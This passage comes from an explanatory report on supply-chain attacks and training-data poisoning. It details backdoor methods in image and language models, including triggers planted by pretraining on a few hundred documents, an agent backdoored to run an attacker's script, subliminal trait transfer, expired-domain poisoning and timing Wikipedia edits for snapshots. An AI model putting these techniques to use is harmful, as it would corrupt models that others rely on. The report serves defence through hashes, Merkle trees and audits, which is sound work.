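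The LiteLLM attack is the clearest case of a stolen credential. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner the project used. The compromise exposed an API token, which is a long-lived password for uploading packages. Malicious LiteLLM releases then appeared on PyPI, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by Mozilla.ai, the project's source on GitHub was clean throughout, so a rebuild from it would have differed from the published package.

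PyPI's report doesn't mention attestations on the malicious releases, and they probably had none. PyPI's attestations normally come with trusted publishing, in which a registered build job uploads the package with a short-lived token, and LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. But if its legitimate releases had no attestations either, a missing one wouldn't have alerted anyone. Pinning versions did help. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version, while the others stayed on an older one.

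On May 11, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites, with valid attestations. The attacker released 84 versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the attacker proposed a change to the project on GitHub, and an automated job ran the proposed code to measure its effect on file size. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that other jobs reuse. Hours later, the real release job loaded the cache. The malicious code then read the job's short-lived login token from memory and used it to publish the packages directly.

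The attacker didn't need to steal a long-lived key or alter the release script. The packages' attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release script and its main branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that the packages were published under the project's trusted identity.

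Several news reports described the attestations as SLSA level 3. The SLSA project says that npm's provenance reaches only level 2, and that a true level 3 service would have prevented the attack by keeping one build's cache away from another build. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its requirements explicitly forbid this kind of cache poisoning. The project also recommends independent rebuilders, who wouldn't have shared TanStack's cache and would have got a different file from the published one if the build was reproducible.

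Rebuilding wouldn't have helped against an attack three weeks later, because the malicious code was already in the source. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that on June 1 someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several Red Hat repositories without review. The normal build jobs then turned it into at least 32 packages with valid SLSA provenance. A rule that accepts only reviewed source might have stopped those packages, and SLSA has recently added a way to record such reviews.

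### What signing is worth after a break-in

Nesbitt, who promotes these tools, concedes that signing alone is "nowhere near sufficient". The argument for signing is that it helps people detect an attack, limit the damage and work out what happened.

If a project's releases always carry attestations, an unattested one is suspicious. Monitors can also watch Rekor for packages newly signed by an unfamiliar identity. In the TanStack case, the release jobs had failed their tests and skipped the normal publishing step, yet packages came out anyway. SLSA argues that an alert for this combination could have shortened the exposure by hours. But people uncovered both big attacks by examining the packages, not the signatures. An outside researcher reported the TanStack attack within about half an hour, and PyPI received 13 reports from LiteLLM users. TanStack admits it was lucky that the malicious code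 broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for hours longer.

There is a stronger case that these measures limit damage. An intruder on a server protected by TUF can do little without the offline keys. A stolen token that expires minutes after the build ends can't be used months later, as a long-lived one can. Even level 2 provenance blocks an attacker who uploads an impostor package under a similar name, if users check which repository it came from.

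Tracing attacks is the best-supported use of signatures and public logs. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, in two rounds. The first releases had valid attestations, and Sigstore's log showed that they came from the project's real release job, which led investigators to a poisoned build cache. The second round had no attestations because the attackers had uploaded it with an old token that nobody had revoked. Investigators could therefore tell the two routes apart and knew they had to close both.

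## How do dirty-label and clean-label backdoors work, and how few examples do they need?

Whether hashes, signatures and independent rebuilds can catch poisoned training data depends on what the poison looks like and how much an attacker needs. A programmer can find password-stealing code by reading it, but a poisoned training example can be an ordinary photograph with the correct label. A few dozen of these in a dataset of 50,000 may be enough for an attack to work.

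### Why a model learns a trigger

During training, a model comes to rely on any feature of the input that helps it predict the labels. In a dirty-label attack, that feature is the trigger, such as a yellow sticker on stop signs labelled "speed limit". Apart from the sticker, these signs look like every other stop sign, so a model that goes by shape and colour gets them wrong. The sticker predicts the label perfectly in the poisoned examples, and since clean photographs have no stickers, learning to use it barely reduces accuracy on them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, add that the examples a model gets wrong usually change its weights the most, which gives a few poisoned images extra influence.

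Before their road-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. They brightened one pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in a corner that was always dark in the original images. They also raised each altered image's label by one, labeling a 3 with this trigger as a 4. The trained model gave the raised label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than an ordinary model's 0.50%.

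The researchers trained the road-sign model on 8,612 photographs, and it learned other triggers just as easily. A sticker of a bomb or a flower worked on about 94% of stop signs. The researchers found three groups of neurons (small computing units) that were active only when the sticker was present. These groups remained after the researchers retrained the model's last layers on Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the sticker.

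Gu and colleagues didn't look for the smallest number of images the attack needed. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and needed only about 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the data.

The wrong labels make such images fairly easy to find. In one test, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The set contained 100 poisoned images, and about 20 of them were among the 300 worst. A buyer who inspected only those 300 would miss the other 80 or so, but seeing about 20 frogs labeled as birds would be enough to warn them that something was wrong with the set.

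Wrong labels can also do damage without any trigger. The author of *Poisoned Acoustics* relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars, and the resulting model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings. Those 48 labels were only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks in the training data, so a percentage of the whole dataset can make an attack sound smaller than it is. (This was one small model, trained three times.)

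### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack that needs no wrong labels. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker alters a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, but the model's internal representation of it now resembles that of the fish photograph.

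That internal description is a list of numbers, called features, which the model computes just before it decides on a class. The attacker looks for the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target (the fish), b is the harmless base image (the dog), and f gives the model's features for an image. The first term measures how far x's features are from the fish's, and the second measures how far its pixels are from the dog's. A larger β gives the second term more weight, which keeps the result looking more like the original dog.

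An annotator who sees the finished image correctly labels it "dog". Training the model to classify an image with fish-like features as a dog moves the boundary between the two classes. The real fish photograph has nearly the same features, so it can also end up on the dog side.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a model in which they retrained only the last layer, a common shortcut. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one poisoned image among about 1,800 training images, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. They warn that a 100% success rate isn't typical, since the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images. The attack was much harder when they retrained the whole network, because the earlier layers adapted and the poisoned image went back to having ordinary features for its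 class. With about 50 poisoned images and some extra preparation, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

Feature collision uses no trigger and the attacker never alters the fish photograph, so strictly speaking it is a targeted attack on one input rather than a backdoor. The attacker must know the model whose features the poisoned image will imitate, but needs no access to the labels or the rest of the data. It may be enough to leave the poisoned image on a website where a data collector will find it.

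### Correct labels with a trigger

The obvious way to make a clean-label backdoor is to put the trigger only on images that already have the label the attacker wants. This mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues added a corner pattern to 1,250 of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. A model can recognise a bird from the bird, so it has little reason to pay attention to a pattern in the corner. (The faint wave on the German "speed limit 50" signs was an attack of this simple kind, which may be why it worked unevenly.)

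Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise. In one version, they used an image-generating model to blend each bird slightly towards another class. In the other, they made small changes to the pixels that mislead a separately trained classifier, although people still see a bird. Then they added the trigger. A model trained on these images could no longer easily get the label from the content, so it relied on the trigger.

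The pixel changes worked better. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. A fainter pattern that people would hardly notice took about 300 images. The attacker can also put a faint pattern in the training data and use a bold one to fool the finished model. In every case where the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, the bold one worked almost always.

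To check the explanation, the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned training images and measured the model's error on them. The error stayed high throughout training, even though the model did well on ordinary images, so the model was using the trigger to classify the poisoned ones. Surprisingly, a little random noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. Their likely explanation is that a model can learn to use the trigger only when the rest of the image is obscured, and then ignore it when the image is clear.

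### What counts as a label in text

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each token serves as the label for the text before it, so nobody assigns labels and there is no separate label file to inspect. In fine-tuning, the label is usually the written answer to a prompt.

A dirty-label example in text is one whose answer a careful reader would reject, such as nonsense after a certain phrase or help with a harmful request that the model should refuse. A clean-label example has an acceptable answer for its question, and the harm comes from a pattern across many answers.

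Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, give an example with bird names. They fine-tuned two small open models on requests to name a bird. If the user was called Michael, the answer was a name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that has since gone out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". Users with other names got names from the same book that are still current. A reviewer might find some of the answers old-fashioned, but they are all real names of birds. Afterwards the researchers asked the models general questions that had nothing to do with birds. One model, Qwen3-8B, took on the persona of someone from the 19th century in 71.9% of its answers to Michael, and rarely did so for anyone else. (Another AI model judged the answers, and the researchers found it lenient.)

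After training on only the 600 examples with old bird names, the models used the old-fashioned persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. The backdoor appeared only when the researchers added 20,000 examples with current names. In the old-name examples, "Michael" and the request for a bird always occur together, so the model can connect the old style with birds rather than with Michael. The added examples show birds without the old style, which makes "Michael" the better predictor. Turner and colleagues also weakened a competing explanation for the label, in their case by degrading the picture.

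Adding clean data also strengthened a backdoor made from mislabelled digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. A model trained on these images classified only 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. A buyer could therefore test a purchased dataset by itself, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing in clean data.

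### 250 documents

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the data an attacker controls, often 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The backdoor worked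 if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, a number that is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the final rise was more than 200 for models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

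One likely reason the share matters so little is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which helps offset the extra clean text they train on. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps with poisoned data to learn the backdoor, however many clean steps come in between.

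Other experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of them switched about equally often. In another, they fine-tuned a chatbot to help with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the result.

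If this holds generally, larger datasets are easier to poison, because they give an outsider more places to insert documents while the number needed stays about the same. An outsider can get pages into web data by buying expired domains or by editing an article just before someone takes a snapshot.

The proportion of poisoned data matters as well as the count. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack on preference data (people's comparisons of answers) failed if less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In their own experiments, adding clean data first strengthened a backdoor, then weakened it once the poison became very sparse.

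Producing gibberish is also an unusually simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without training the model further. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

After pretraining, developers typically fine-tune a model on good answers, then train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If these steps removed backdoors, poisoned web text would matter much less.

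Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put models through all of these stages. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script whenever it came across a file path containing the word "anthropic".

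The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rate was 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Counting one success in 32 tries favors the attacker, but a widely used agent may well encounter the trigger that often. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as agents trained on clean data.

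The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The largest agent reached only 3.2% when trained on transcripts in which an assistant sees the trigger and runs the command. The 92.7% came from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a software update note mentioning that a certain path now starts the script. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact. The prose documents are also harder to spot when checking the data, because they look like technical documentation and a reader would have to know that the rule is malicious.

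A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, with a success rate of 10.5%. When the researchers reduced the poison for that trigger to 2,500 documents, the rate fell to 1.4%, though they tested this in only one training run. A poisoning rate of 0.1% was about half a million documents. So nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can reliably plant a behaviour like this one.

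Hu and colleagues also kept the amount of web text fixed, so their experiment doesn't test the claim that the count matters more than the share. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) doesn't test it either. It reproduced two older pretraining backdoors, including the gibberish one, in a model trained on 210 billion tokens, but with about 0.1% of the data poisoned. There is also some evidence against the claim. In the German-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

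The following figures come from different tasks and measures of success, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels with a trigger, images (Turner and colleagues) | About 75 | 0.15% | Backdoor works well |
| Correct labels with a trigger, images (Turner and colleagues) | 75 | 0.15% | Over 50% success for half of the classes |
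| Feature collision, last layer retrained (Shafahi and colleagues) | 1 | About 0.06% | Every target misclassified |
| Feature collision, whole network retrained (Shafahi and colleagues) | About 50 | About 0.1% | Up to 60% success |
| Old bird names, fine-tuning (Clarke and colleagues) | 600 | About 3% | Old-fashioned persona in 71.9% of answers to the trigger name |
| Gibberish, pretraining, largest model (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 0.00016% | Backdoor works, later training untested |
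| Malicious command, rare trigger, after all later training (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, at least once in 32 tries |

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that such text can pass on a trait that doesn't appear anywhere in it, and they called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

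1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

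The student has to start from the same base model as the teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes this condition in its description of the effect, and Clarke and colleagues report that Cloud's team found it necessary. The reason may be that the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same starting weights could then learn to imitate those choices by changing internally as the teacher did, and so also acquire the love of cats. In a model with different weights, numbers and cats wouldn't be connected in the same way. An attacker using this effect would therefore have to know or guess which model the buyer will fine-tune.

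The data can be ordinary text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that favored a certain animal to paraphrase ordinary text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the result with tigers, using paraphrases of Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers. These labels are about as clean as possible, since a reviewer could compare each paraphrase with the original and find nothing wrong.

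The effect is often fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method worked in only one of four models and failed for more complicated ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans". Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights, and that it disappears when they train all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one of their tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. Clarke and colleagues did transfer a trait when training all the weights, although in most of those runs it faded as training went on.

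Training data can produce a backdoor even if it contains no examples of the backdoor behavior. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English, although the data contained no German words.

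They explain the role of the clean lists with a simple formula for L, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

In this formula, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the constants are hand-picked. The formula also doesn't explain why another model learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

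*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer skills and backdoors as well as harmless animal preferences. People can't see the patterns in the data, so *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that investigators have to use the model itself to find them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this by searching for a readable instruction that has the same effect as the dataset. In the standard experiment, their method reliably recovers an instruction that names the hidden trait, sometimes even when the student didn't pick up the trait. It also works when the dataset is mixed with unrelated data, and on real preference data filtered to keep only the examples that favour a trait. Every record in the filtered data is genuine and unaltered, so the trait comes entirely from the selection.

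## Can hashes show that you have the data its maker released?

Hashes are most useful when data can change after its maker releases it. This is a serious risk for large image datasets because many makers release a list of web addresses instead of the pictures. They do this because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. The pictures stay on servers that other people run, and those people can change them at any time. CommonPool, for example, is a table with 12.8 billion entries. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), each entry gives a picture's web address, its accompanying text and details such as the picture's hash, and every user has to download the pictures from the web.

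### Buying expired addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. If the owner of a web domain stops paying to renew it, someone else can take it over and decide what every later user of the dataset downloads from it. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maker saw one picture at an address and the user gets another. Of the five points of tampering, it happens at delivery.

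The team looked for expired domains in ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned pictures, roughly 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

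The buyer of a domain can't edit the captions, which are in the maker's list. To test whether this prevents poisoning, the researchers picked cheap domains with pictures whose captions mentioned a chosen label, such as "apple". In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 of those pictures (0.00025% of the data) with a single unrelated one and trained a model on the result. They did this for ten different labels, and the model gave the unrelated picture the chosen label in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a filter classify harmless pictures as pornographic and succeeded about 90% of the time.

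These are dirty-label examples because the captions no longer fit the pictures, even though the attacker changed only the pictures. The owner of a domain could also upload clean-label poison, such as a real picture of an apple with a faint trigger. A hash check would catch both, because it only tests whether the file has changed.

To see whether people still downloaded the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only "not found" errors. They also searched for real attacks by looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, one domain seemed to fit, but its new owner was a reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. They found no attack on LAION-400M,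 though they could check only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed pictures.

### The cost of rejecting every mismatch

The maker of a dataset can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture next to its address, so that the download program can discard any picture whose hash differs. If the maker's list can be trusted, the new owner of an expired domain can't get a replacement picture accepted. The owner can still withhold pictures, but the list shows which ones are missing.

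Most changes to pictures on the web are harmless, but the rule discards those pictures too. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions from 2018 and downloaded the pictures from the same addresses again in 2023.

| Conceptual Captions | Pictures |
|---|---|
| In the 2018 copy | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with the original hash | 1.1 million |

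A user who rejected every picture whose hash had changed would lose 1.8 million pictures that were still available and keep only a third of the original dataset. Hashes change when websites resize, crop or reformat pictures, or replace them with sharper versions.

A hash identifies a file, but files with different hashes can give a model the same input. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined MalNet-Image, a dataset of pictures made from the code of Android apps. No two app files had the same hash, but 16.6% of the pictures were exact duplicates, because apps can contain identical code and differ only in their signatures or descriptions.

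Dead links shrink these datasets before anyone checks a hash. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports an attempt to download part of the DataComp collection that retrieved 76.1% of the pictures. Removing damaged and low-quality files, mostly pictures that were too small, left 39.6%. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for a collection of disaster photographs that replaces each dead link with another picture from the list. The user gets the planned number of pictures, but two people who use it at different times can get different datasets.

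### Why a more tolerant hash doesn't solve this

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records which squares are brighter than average. Resizing the picture or saving it again barely changes the hash, so a user could accept pictures whose perceptual hash is close to the published one. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes.

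A perceptual hash has to give similar pictures similar values, and an attacker can use this to search for a match. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes how to make small changes to one picture until its hash is close to that of a completely different picture. An attacker can do this on their own computer, because anyone who checks the hashes needs a copy of the program that computes them.

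Some poisoned pictures may match the original's hash without the attacker having to search for a match, because a hash that ignores small changes may also ignore a trigger such as a faint wave or a small sticker. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would keep more of the data but wouldn't meaningfully prevent their attack. A user therefore has to choose between losing many good pictures and accepting some that an attacker could have altered.

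### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

When Carlini and colleagues began, only two of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, had cryptographic hashes of the pictures. Both were older collections of celebrity photographs, and neither had an official download program. For each dataset, the researchers looked at the six most popular unofficial programs and found only one that checked the hashes. With PubFig, the user had to run that check separately.

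| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Hashes at first | After the researchers' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Cryptographic, of the pictures | Already had them |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | Cryptographic, of the pictures | Already had them |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | None | Added SHA-256 |
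| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | None | Added SHA-256 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | Only of the address and caption | Added SHA-256 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | Perceptual | Not among those that added SHA-256 |

The early LAION-2B-en hashes would have revealed an edited caption but not a new image at the same URL, because they did not cover the image itself.

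Six datasets added SHA-256 hashes after the warning: LAION-400M, three parts of LAION-5B, Conceptual Captions and its successor, Conceptual 12M. CommonPool has had hashes since its release, and *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced it, lists them as a safeguard against poisoning. Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, also gives a hash with each address, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand also recommend that makers publish a hash of every item and that users discard whatever doesn't match.

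Checking has improved less. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the check is still off by default. The page suggests the check to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the images it rejects are fine. Three large datasets released after the first version of the Carlini paper had no hashes.

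The academic reviewers of that paper objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. They also said that LAION made its hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one."

Another weakness of hashes that a maker adds years later is that they can only cover a copy that still exists. Carlini and colleagues note that nobody had kept the original files of LAION-400M, and by April 2022, five months after its release, about 175 million of its pictures looked at least slightly different. If someone computes the hashes from a later download, a match shows only that the user has the same picture as that download.

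Users also have to check each picture's hash before the picture is altered. Img2dataset normally shrinks pictures to 256 by 256 pixels before saving them, and the DataComp version blurs faces. The published hash applies to the original file, so it can't verify the finished folder. Someone who passes that folder on would have to make a new manifest for it.

Besides catching attackers, a manifest can reveal accidental errors and help people remove harmful data from old copies. *LoCaR* (2026) used a public copy of RefCOCOg, a collection of photographs with descriptions of the objects in them. The copy lacked the training data, and the loading program silently returned the validation and test data instead. The size of the data and the usual statistics looked plausible, but comparing the files with a manifest of the original training data would have revealed the mistake immediately. LAION removed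 2,236 links from its dataset after comparing it with lists of known child abuse material, and says that people with older versions can compare them with the new list and remove the same entries. The same method would work for poisoned entries once somebody had identified them.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

A hash doesn't help if an attacker changes the data before the maker computes the hash. Wikipedia doesn't let automated programs copy its live pages, so developers train on snapshots that it publishes regularly. Anyone can edit most articles, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But if a malicious edit is on a page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, so the attacker needs to control the page only briefly. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

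At the time of the study, Wikipedia started a snapshot of its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in numerical order at a fairly steady speed, which took nearly a day. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would reach a particular article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

Here t₀ is the published start time of the current snapshot, t′₀ is the start time of the previous one, and t′ is when the program reached the article last time. If it got there six hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. Wikipedia doesn't publish t′, but the researchers could narrow it down by checking which edits were in the previous snapshot. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes.

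They then compared this with how quickly volunteers undo edits. About 32% of the corrections took more than an hour, which is enough time for an attacker whose timing is imprecise. They estimated that well-timed edits could have ended up in the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. In 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for bans and limits on rapid editing. Those would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%, but an attacker would need far less than that.

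Everyone who downloads the poisoned snapshot gets a file with the same hash, so the file passes the check. If someone later removes the malicious edit, the corrected copy will no longer match that hash and will fail the check.

Carlini and colleagues suggest two ways to make the timing harder:

- Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. The attacker would no longer know when to strike, and since volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 90% of articles would be safe from a single edit at a random time.
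- It could hold each snapshot back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave about a fifth as much vandalism.

Both depend on someone recognising the edit as malicious. An attacker could choose articles that few people watch, or repeat the edit after someone removes it. A sentence that sounds like ordinary technical documentation, like those in the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues, might survive any waiting period.

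General web crawls are even harder to check with hashes because, as the NSA guidance points out, they have no curated original for a hash to refer to. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

### A Merkle tree over eight road signs

A manifest with billions of hashes is a large file. A Merkle tree reduces it to a single hash, called the root, and still lets users check individual records. Go's public log of package hashes uses the same method.

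Suppose a dataset has eight labelled photographs of road signs, with one hash for each record, h1 to h8. Each hash covers the label as well as the file, as in *Poisoned Acoustics*. Someone then changes the label of record 3 from "stop" to "speed limit 50".

| Level | Hashes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | h3 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | h34 |
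| Groups of four | h1234, h5678 | h1234 |
| Root | h12345678 | The root |

The root no longer matches the one the maker published. The other half of the tree stays the same, so if the maker corrects a record, it has to recompute only four of the fifteen hashes.

A user who has only record 3 and the published root can check that the record belongs to the dataset. The seller sends three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, and the user does the rest:

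1. Compute h3 from the record and combine it with h4 to get h34.
2. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
3. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

To pass off a false record, the seller would have to find different data with the same hash, which isn't feasible. Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. For a record in Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion entries, 33 hashes would be enough, or about one kilobyte with SHA-256. Such proofs would suit people who use only part of a large collection, as many users of the LAION datasets do, but they wouldn't show that whoever selected the part did so fairly.

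A dishonest maker could still give different users different roots, so Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the list of addresses, captions and hashes in a transparency log.

A Merkle tree also commits the maker to whatever the dataset contained when the maker built the tree. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, 48 trucks have the label "car". The training program would stop if an intruder changed those labels after the maker built the tree, because the root would no longer match, but the check would pass if an annotator had changed them beforehand. The paper includes a compromised annotation company among its possible attackers, so it overstates the case when it describes hashes, Merkle trees and signatures as the only reliable defences. Its simpler suggestion of measuring accuracy separately for each class would have revealed a model that misses nearly every truck, as long as the test labels were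 correct.

### Checking while the model trains

Many buyers check a dataset only when they download it, if at all. Someone inside the buyer's company could later change the stored copy. To rule this out, the training program would have to check the data each time it loads it, which takes time.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, made this faster by moving the work to the graphics processor, the chip that does the training. A Merkle tree doesn't fit well here because training programs shuffle the records and often mix several datasets. Gan and Ghodsi instead add up the hashes of the records, using a method called lattice hashing:

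H = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

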